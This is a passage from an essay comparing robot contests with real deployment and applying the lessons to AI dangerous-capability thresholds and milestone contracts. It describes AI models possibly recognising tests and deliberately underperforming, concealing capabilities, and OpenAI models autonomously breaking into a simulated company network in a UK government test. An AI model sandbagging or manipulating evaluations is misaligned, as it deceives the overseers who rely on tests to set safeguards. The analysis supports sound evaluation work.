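Driverless taxis took longest to arrive but now do far more paid work than humanoids. Waymo provided 50,000 trips a week in May 2024, according to Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News, and more than 500,000 in early November 2026, according to Sacra. Most of that growth came more than 18 years after the desert race. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

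The founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand do actual work. Customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Agility's slides list three robots at GXO, and Nexithon Technologies says the robots there have handled more than 100,000 totes since 2024. If that count was current in October 2026, it comes to about 120 totes a day for the whole site. Neither company has published the robots' working hours, so outsiders can't calculate how fast each robot works.

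Agility had $1.8 million in sales and a $140 million operating loss in 2025 (Crowe, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, 2026). GXO's chief executive has said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids. GXO still plans to use Agility's Digit at two more sites from early 2027 (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). It may also take up to 1,000 humanoids from Apptronik over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

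Digit's job is much easier than the work the 2015 finals represented. DARPA wanted robots that could enter places too dangerous for people, whereas the customers GeekWire lists make, move or sell goods. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), which is not a strong source, reports that every Digit works in a cage or a separate zone because it cannot yet detect people. The nine years in the table are therefore the time it took to reach a simpler job in a prepared environment.

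The only large figure relevant to picking is Amazon's total of 1 million robots by mid-2025. This total includes mobile robots that carry goods around the warehouse, so it does not show how many can pick up a product.

### Other reasons for delay

A capable machine can still cost too much, so a long gap between a win and practical use does not prove that the winning machine lacked competence. In 2005 a long-range laser scanner cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000, according to Scientific American, and many vehicles carried several. Cost remains a problem for Waymo. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other businesses, so these figures do not show Waymo's own loss.

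Agility's finances are also hard to judge. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, calculates that early customers will pay $100,000 a year for each new Digit, and compares this with the $125,000 that materials cost for the previous model. Over the three-year contract, however, each robot should bring in $300,000. Demand is a more serious concern, because all 1,000 robots in the order are for a single customer with ties to Agility.

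Companies also need permission to operate in new places, so the date of an expansion doesn't show when the cars became able to drive there. In August 2026 California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into areas including Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo then reported an area covering 18 counties, up from five (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

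An accident can force a company to stop its whole service as well as pay compensation. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, began commercial service in San Francisco in 2022. It took its cars off the streets after its handling of an accident in autumn 2023, and by August 2024 it was still using safety drivers, according to Fortune (2024). Companies that saw this happen have good reason to wait longer than their engineers think necessary.

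A delay is weak evidence of incompetence, because competent machines face delays too. Suppose a competent machine has a 60% chance of taking ten years to enter regular use, and an incompetent one has a 95% chance. A ten-year delay would then raise the odds of incompetence by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6.

Direct evidence of what a machine could not do is more useful than the length of the delay. Stanley's builders wrote in 2006 that it could not drive in traffic, which is a better reason to doubt that it was ready for city streets than the 14 years that followed the race. Similarly, if Digit needs a cage because it cannot detect people, it lacks an ability that many jobs require, whatever regulators decide.

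### From nine runs in ten to a working year

Reliability is partly a matter of competence, but contests are usually too short to measure it at the level a paid service needs. If failures happen at random, the formula for finishing the desert race works for hours as well as miles:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−t / M)

A machine that completes nine out of ten one-hour runs averages about 9.5 hours between failures (−1 / ln(0.9)). If a service needs an average of 5,000 hours between failures, that is more than 500 times as long.

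| | M = 9.5 hours | M = 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a one-hour run | 90% | 99.98% |
| Completes ten one-hour runs in a row | 35% | 99.8% |
| Completes an eight-hour shift | 43% | 99.8% |
| Failures in a 2,000-hour working year | About 210 | 0.4 |

A spectator who watched one run of each machine would probably see both finish. Even after ten runs, the less reliable machine would have a 35% chance of a perfect record. Its owner would discover that it was unreliable during the first or second shift.

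Proving that a machine is reliable also takes time, even when the machine already is reliable. To be 95% confident that M is at least 5,000 hours, testers need about 15,000 hours without a failure, because e^(−3) is about 5%. One robot would have to run day and night for 625 days. A hundred robots could do it in just over six days, but few companies will build a hundred robots before they have evidence that the design works.

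The humanoids of 2015 were far below this level. Atkeson and colleagues reported that their Atlas had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days". They could not repair it themselves and often ran it with parts not working. Its two electric forearms were rarely both working, and the team later regretted planning to hold the drill with two hands.

The kind of failure matters as much as how often it happens. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car, or one for every 206 miles. That is only about ten times the distance that Stanley averaged between failures in July 2005. But each of Stanley's failures forced a person to take over the driving, whereas a Waymo car can stop and wait for advice, so a taxi service can operate even if its cars need help this often. Collisions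 at that rate would make the service unworkable, but Waymo reported 201 in the same period, including minor contact, or one for every 166,000 miles.

### Did the contests cause the later progress?

DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, told Scientific American that he wanted the desert race to energise engineers and "take the technical excuse off the table", so that nobody could go on claiming that driverless vehicles were impossible. He did not expect it to produce a robot that the military could move straight into mass production. By that standard, the race could succeed even if Stanley, the winner, was useless outside a desert.

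The most concrete evidence is a laser scanner that David Hall built for the 2005 race. A robot with several separate lasers needs exact data on where each one points, or it will map obstacles in the wrong place. An Indiana team's Jeep had 11 lasers, and when something knocked its sensors out of alignment during qualifying, it ran over hay bales and caught fire. Hall avoided this problem by fixing 64 lasers inside one platform that spun ten times a second. In trials before the race, his scanner could detect a person-sized obstacle from up to 500 feet (about 150 metres) away.

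Hall's vehicle was not among the five finishers in 2005, so the results did not show that the scanner was one of the race's most useful products. His company, Velodyne, went on to sell it, and leading teams used it in the Urban Challenge two years later.

People also moved from the races into industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project, and Chris Urmson, who had worked on the Red Team's Sandstorm, later ran it. Both Thrun and Whittaker said commercial investors had made them lucrative offers in the days before the 2005 race, when no vehicle had yet finished a Grand Challenge. A team from Berkeley had also just launched a company, Motion Zero, which planned to sell equipment for keeping sensors steady on satellites and weapons.

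The race probably brought driverless taxis forward, though nobody can say by how many years. Military research had made little progress before the race. But computers would have become faster and cheaper after 2005 anyway, and some of these engineers would probably have worked on driverless cars without the race.

The evidence is weaker for humanoids. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Agility Robotics described itself as a 2015 spin-off from Oregon State University with "DARPA-funded academic roots", but did not credit the Robotics Challenge. DARPA had also funded university robotics research outside the contest, so the company might exist even if the finals had never taken place.

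One team at the finals did hope for quick commercial use. Its robot had driven the vehicle course in under a minute, and its leader was in preliminary talks with a Las Vegas hotel chain about using such robots for room service or moving supplies. "If you can drive an ATV, you can drive a forklift," he told Inside Autonomous Vehicles. That is often true of people, but he was inferring a robot's competence from its performance, which Brooks warned against. GXO's contract came nine years later and was for a different company's robot to carry totes.

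If contests do speed up progress, the delay between a win and practical ability is a less reliable measure of what the winning robot could do. A narrow win might attract enough money and engineers to produce the missing ability within a few years. Someone looking back at that short gap might wrongly conclude that the winning robot had been nearly ready for practical use.

### Which wins led to practical use soonest

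By the dates in the table, practical use came soonest for product picking, then for humanoids, and last for driverless cars. This is almost the reverse of the order we would expect if stronger passes led to faster use. The desert race had the longest gap, even though it allowed no human help after the start and was long enough to eliminate unreliable vehicles. The gap was five years shorter for the 2015 finals, where operators did much of the perception.

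Differences between the jobs explain the order better. A warehouse can keep people away from a robot, and a dropped product costs little. Waymo's cars had to share streets with people who had not agreed to take part, and a mistake could kill one of them. Amazon's contest also had the advantage of testing something close to the job Amazon wanted done.

This explanation is plausible, but three fields are too few to establish it. The later contests also started with better computers and learning software, which alone could have shortened the gaps. Even if the gaps were unrelated to the contest dates, there would be a one-in-six chance of three gaps running from longest to shortest in date order. The choice of fields also favours short gaps, because a contest that ended in 2017 cannot yet have a gap of 14 years, and a field that never reached practical use would have no end point to put in the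 table.

Household robots will help test whether prepared workplaces were the main reason for the shorter gaps. Holson's 2025 challenge used chores that people want done, and most mistakes with a sock or a sandwich do little harm. But families will not put a robot in a cage or rearrange their kitchens every time it learns a task. If prepared workplaces were the main reason, home robots should take longer to reach regular paid use than warehouse pickers did, even though a company completed most of Holson's tasks in three months.

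## What the cases imply for dangerous-capability thresholds

Robot contest organizers hope that a machine will succeed, but AI developers run some tests they hope their models will fail, because a model that passed could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Developers use these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model passes by showing the dangerous ability, so a false pass causes a false alarm, while a false fail leaves a real danger unnoticed.

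### Three companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four thresholds for the company's Claude models. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons that might cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it could replace the few world-leading experts a team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. The third concerns AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage serious enough to make a global catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns automated research and development, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

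The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. According to AI News, a model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

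The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company runs tests meant to alert its staff before a model reaches a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company reviews the safeguards before releasing it.

None of these companies uses a fixed test with a set passing standard. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its requirement for tests specified in advance, partly because such tests might miss new risks. It now weighs its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its tests. Developers cannot train a model to do well or badly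 on a test that has not been fixed, but without a fixed test the outcome depends heavily on the judgment of people who work for the company that built the model.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become more flexible. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies do not. If it crosses the R&D threshold, for example, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats. It recommends that the industry also make a strong case that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

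### When a narrow skill is enough

A model that passes a weapons or cyberattack threshold can be dangerous even without general competence, because each of these thresholds stands for a specific harm. Suppose a model can break into one common type of company network but is poor at everything else. Every company with that type of network is still in danger. Chollet accepted measuring skill alone when the task is the end goal, and for an attacker, breaking in is the end goal.

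The test must still resemble the harm it is meant to warn of. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, participants look for hidden text by exploiting flaws that the organisers have usually planted. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one such exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That was a large improvement, but it was weaker evidence of the ability to attack networks whose owners had tried to remove the flaws.

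The problem with milestone challenges applies directly to the R&D threshold, because the threshold stands for a broad ability. AI researchers choose questions, design experiments, write code and notice when a result looks wrong. A model might be excellent at writing code and still speed up research very little, just as a robot might turn a valve without being able to recognise one.

Anthropic considers its R&D threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automated research to a substantial degree, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If developers would normally get 3 times as much computing power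 and 3 times as much efficiency in a year, the two together give:

normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled progress in one year = 9 × 9 = 81 times

The second case depends on results instead of performance on a set task, so nobody can meet it by rehearsing. Judging driverless cars by when paid rides began has the same advantage. The drawbacks of both are that the results arrive late and have other causes, such as more staff or more computing power.

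### Why a developer may prefer to fail

A team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge wanted its robot to pass and kept working on whatever had made the robot fail. An AI developer may have to delay a profitable release or pay for better security if its model passes a test for a dangerous ability, so it has less reason to find out why a model failed.

Carmakers have faced the same incentive in emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a developer can get a false fail simply by not trying very hard.

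Developers also have reasons to report dangerous abilities. Customers and investors like capable models, and a company that sells shares can get into legal trouble if it hides a serious risk. A developer can also reduce the temptation to underreport these abilities by assuming that its new models could have them. In late 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, so a reassuring test result mattered less.

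Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools, letting it write out its reasoning, or taking the best of many attempts. Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

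Fine-tuning can matter even more. Physical Intelligence taught its robots most of Holson's chores with less than nine hours of demonstrations per chore. A test of the model before fine-tuning would have revealed little about what it could do a week later. Similarly, if an attacker could steal a model and train it further, a test done before that training may miss what the attacker could achieve.

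A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. No robot in the desert race could tell a practice run from the real one, but Anthropic's policy considers the possibility that AI will become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes. OpenAI made the ability to conceal capabilities one of its research categories in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

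The odds formula shows how much the evidence from a failed test depends on elicitation. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it fails the test 98% of the time. If they test so thoroughly that a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time, a fail lowers the probability that the model has it to about 5%. If poor elicitation means that a capable model fails 60% of the time, a fail lowers it only to 38%. Repeating the test helps if the first failure was bad luck, but much less if the model holds back every time.

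How sure a developer needs to be depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, extra safeguards are worthwhile when:

p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of unnecessary safeguards

If missing a danger would do 50 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile whenever p, the probability of danger, is above 1/51, or about 2%. The 5% left after the thorough test is still above this threshold, so it would not justify relaxing them. False alarms also do harm, since safeguards can block useful work and people may stop taking repeated alarms seriously. But when the possible harm is very large, a false fail is usually worse than a false alarm.

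### Breaking into a simulated company

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of a test in which OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so the models had to find a way in that the designers had not put there. This makes the test more realistic than a capture-the-flag exercise. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the designers had worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for five months.

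| Model | Successful runs | OpenAI's cybersecurity level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Critical |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute had expected its test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). Holson had made a similar mistake about household chores.

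The task was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. This was the right choice for measuring ability, since an attacker might find a way around the safeguards, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could do.

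GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the models attacked the same network with the same head start every time.

OpenAI rated its own models cautiously, announcing that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Under OpenAI's standard, doubt is enough to raise the rating, whereas a robot team had to show that its machine could do the job. The institute considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models, and its test ranked the three models in the same order as OpenAI's ratings. Bean and colleagues list agreement between two measures as a sign of validity, though it counts for less if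 OpenAI had already seen the institute's results.

Many networks have less protection than Zero Energy, and an attacker needs no skill beyond those the test measures to damage them. A company with security staff on duty could reasonably think the test overstates its own risk. The National Cyber Security Centre treated the result as a real warning and said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

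### How much AI research does Claude do?

For AI research, the answer depends much more on the measure.

| Measure | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% (September) |
| Anthropic's AI R&D in which Claude at least collaborated | Over 90% (August) |
| Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude led | 26% (August) |
| Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude did with full autonomy | None (August) |
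| Best model's agreement with experts about research proposals | 60%, where guessing gives 50% (August) |

The first figure comes from a securities filing Anthropic made in October, as Infobae reported. The next three come from a single exercise, which IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude did over 90% of the research, about a quarter of it or none, depending on which ratings a reader counts as Claude doing the work.

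Anthropic published the figures to make AI development more visible to the public. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. Until then, Claude is grading its own contribution. The share of work it led was below 1% in February. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because a constant bias in the ratings would affect every month equally.

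Writing most of the code does not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half ten times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) = 1.8

If coding is half the work of research, eliminating coding time would only double the speed of research. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that if nobody can speed up the other half, a team that wastes no code can use at most twice as much of it. When code output grows much more than that, either some of the code adds little or researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work.

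The last measure in the table tests judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model's choices matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have been little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had broken into Zero Energy in every run, scored below chance.

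These results can all be right, because people at Anthropic can choose the projects while Claude does a growing share of the work on them. Poor judgement of proposals is a good reason to doubt that a model meets one case in Anthropic's threshold, being able to replace every researcher. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the other case, a doubling in the speed of research, because that could happen with people still choosing the projects.

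### A threshold at the edge of measurement

The pace of progress should settle the second case, but estimates of it have been close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen a private version of the report, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

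That review was part of METR's larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the study and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. The judges of a mouse race would have had the same problem if they had needed to decide how much memory makes a "thinking mouse".

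Anthropic's policy allows it to act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

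Acting on expectations avoids waiting for evidence that arrives too late, but outsiders have little chance of checking a forecast they cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion and few of the reasons for it.

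Surveying Anthropic's researchers has not solved the problem. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic wrote that month that concluding the threshold had not been reached required more subjective assessments than it would like. Limits based on computing power or on how well a model predicts text would be easier to measure, but they are less directly related to the ability that matters.

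The policy does not automatically require a pause at this threshold. But Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Peak ability and consistency

A model's best performance can be far better than its usual performance, and some risks depend on the best while others depend on the usual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right across repeated tries and close variants.

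On about one question in seven, a model that might look competent on one try would fail on another try or on a slightly different version of the question. A user who saw only one set of answers might therefore think that the models had almost mastered the material. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

METR's estimates of how long a task AI can handle show a similar gap. METR measures a task's length by the time people need for it, and publishes estimates of the length a model completes half the time and the length it completes 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% figure is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

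The next table shows why an attacker and an employer should look at different numbers. It assumes that attempts are independent.

| Chance of success in one attempt | At least one success in 60 attempts | 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 36% |

A model that succeeds 5% of the time may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, while even one that succeeds 95% of the time would be too unreliable for a company that wants AI to carry out 20 steps without supervision. Taking the best of many attempts is therefore often the right way to test for misuse, even though it overstated how reliable Holson's robots would be in a home.

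Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who has broken into a network will know it, but a person with little training may be unable to tell which of 60 answers about a dangerous chemical is correct. Failed attempts can also alert defenders. An attacker who can't recognise a success, or can't risk detection, needs a model that succeeds consistently, so a test that counts a single success may exaggerate the danger.

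The R&D threshold depends on both a model's best and worst performance. A model that produces one brilliant idea in a hundred could speed up research if people or software can easily pick that idea out. But a model that replaces all of Anthropic's researchers would have to detect its own mistakes, because nobody else would be there to catch them.

### Which contest rules carry over

Some of the rules that made robot contests better evidence work equally well in tests for dangerous capabilities. New, unpublished tasks prevent a model from repeating memorised answers and make it less likely to recognise the test. Other rules need to change with the kind of threshold.

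| Rule | Threshold for a specific harm | Threshold for broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| Many events | Use the highest score, because one dangerous skill is enough | Check the lowest scores, because weak areas can hold up the rest |
| Limits on human help | Allow the help an attacker would have | Measure with and without help |
| Special equipment | Supply the tools an attacker could get | Supply the tools researchers normally use |
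| Counting runs | Count a single success if an attacker could keep trying | Count the failures as well |

A total score like HuroCup's would be a poor way to assess misuse risk, because a model that was excellent at cyberattacks and useless at everything else would get a low total and still be dangerous.

Contest organisers can improve a task by imagining the simplest system that would pass it. People testing for dangerous capabilities should also imagine the most dangerous model that would fail. It might fail because it had only one attempt, lacked a common tool or had safeguards that made it refuse. Testers can fix each of these problems by changing the test, as the AI Security Institute did when it switched off the safeguards. It is harder to correct for a model detecting that it is being tested, but testers can make the test look more like ordinary use and compare the result with what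 the model does in real work.

AI tests also need replacing more often than robot courses did. HuroCup's organisers had years to lengthen their marathon. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models beat it on their first attempt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

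Who judges the result matters more for capability thresholds than for robot contests, because a developer that assesses its own model has a direct interest in the result, whereas DARPA gained nothing when a particular team won. Anthropic's policy requires external review when a model has crossed the R&D threshold and the company has also removed important information from the public Risk Report. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

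Outside reviewers have so far worked under tight limits. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A right of veto still makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers cannot know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

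## Promises, contracts and laws that depend on a milestone

A milestone-based commitment is a promise, contract or rule that takes effect once someone reaches a stated milestone. A capability threshold in a developer's policy is one kind, and investors, shareholders and legislatures rely on others. A false pass in a robot contest mostly misleads spectators, but a false pass under a contract can transfer money or rights to the wrong party.

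### The parts of a commitment

Suppose a city council promises a company permits for 500 delivery robots once a robot can cross the city safely. The council wants to protect pedestrians, but each part of the promise can fail to serve that purpose.

| Part | In the council's promise | How the wording can miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (the event that matters) | A robot can cross the city safely | One robot crosses, but the permits cover 500 |
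| Measure (how people tell that it happened) | One crossing without a collision | The company chooses empty streets at 5 a.m. |
| Judge | The company's own engineer | The engineer's employer gains from a pass |
| Consequence | All 500 permits at once | So much depends on one run that it pays to build a robot just for that run |
| Procedure for revision | None | The streets get busier, and nobody can change the test |

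### The general intelligence clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from OpenAI's 2018 charter onwards, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not explain how to count the work or compare the performance, so it provides no way to measure whether AGI has been achieved. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest because, as TechRadar points out, it alone could declare AGI and stood to regain valuable rights by doing so.

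In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more exact definition of AGI in 2023. Under that definition, they would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This is a poor definition of general intelligence. OpenAI could earn $100 billion from a popular product with narrow abilities, which would be a false pass. It could also build a system that outperformed people at most work but make little money because rivals had equally good systems, which would be a false fail. The definition makes more sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed.

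In October 2025, the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI's announcement. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one.

The same agreement made the verdict less important. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, including models developed after AGI. PPC Land reports that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, the agreement would limit the computing power for those models to a level well above what developers had used to train the leading models of the time.

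In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the clause has been removed, and The Decoder also reports its removal.

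With fixed dates, nobody has to judge whether AGI has been reached, and neither company can bring the dates forward by redefining intelligence. OpenAI gave greater predictability as a reason for the change. The drawback is that the contract no longer depends on what the technology can do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will still have its licence, regardless of what the founders intended in 2018.

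### A million robots and a million robotaxis

Elon Musk's 2025 pay award from Tesla depends on milestones that are much easier to count. It consists of 423.7 million shares in 12 portions, according to R&D World. To earn each portion, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a new level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last. He must also reach some of 12 operational milestones. The third portion requires any three of them, the fourth any four, and so on, according to a table published by the pay consultancy Meridian (2025).

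Four of these milestones concern products: 20 million vehicles, 10 million paid subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robots delivered, and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. The other eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and certain other costs. Musk could therefore earn eight of the 12 portions without Tesla delivering any robots, if profits and market value rose far enough.

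Short descriptions of the robot milestone differ on which machines count. Meridian lists robots, while R&D World lists units of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, spoke of "our Optimus and bots" in an interview that the company filed with the US securities regulator. Her wording suggests a category wider than Optimus. The difference matters because a million small wheeled machines would be much easier to build than a million humanoids.

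The next table tests the headline wording on some possible cases.

| Case | Does it fit the headline wording? | Would it show broad ability? |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid works full shifts in varied warehouses | Yes | Yes |
| A humanoid greets visitors in a hotel lobby | Yes | No |
| A humanoid works while a person steers it remotely | Yes | Very little |
| A wheeled robot carries trays along one corridor | Yes, unless only Optimus counts | No |
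| A car carries passengers across a city with no driver | Yes | Yes, for driving |
| A car carries passengers with a safety driver aboard | Unclear | Little |
| A car gives one paid ride a week on a fixed route | Unclear | Little |

Only precise definitions in the contract can settle the unclear cases. "Delivered" is the weakest word in the list because a robot can leave the factory and then do no real work, as most of the humanoids that customers installed in 2025 did. "In commercial operation" is better because somebody must be using the car, but Waymo was operating commercially while most of its rides still had safety drivers.

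The market value requirement is a useful second check. Tesla must meet each level on both a 30-day and a six-month average, so a brief surge in the share price is not enough. A million robots sitting idle in storage might also not raise the company's market value. But investors watch the same robot videos as everyone else and can also overestimate the robots' competence.

Shareholders may not care whether the robots have broad abilities. If they want sales, deliveries are a reasonable measure, and a million robots that only greet hotel guests would satisfy them as long as the hotels paid. The payout becomes misleading when someone outside the contract treats it as evidence that general-purpose robots have arrived.

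### Laws that count computation

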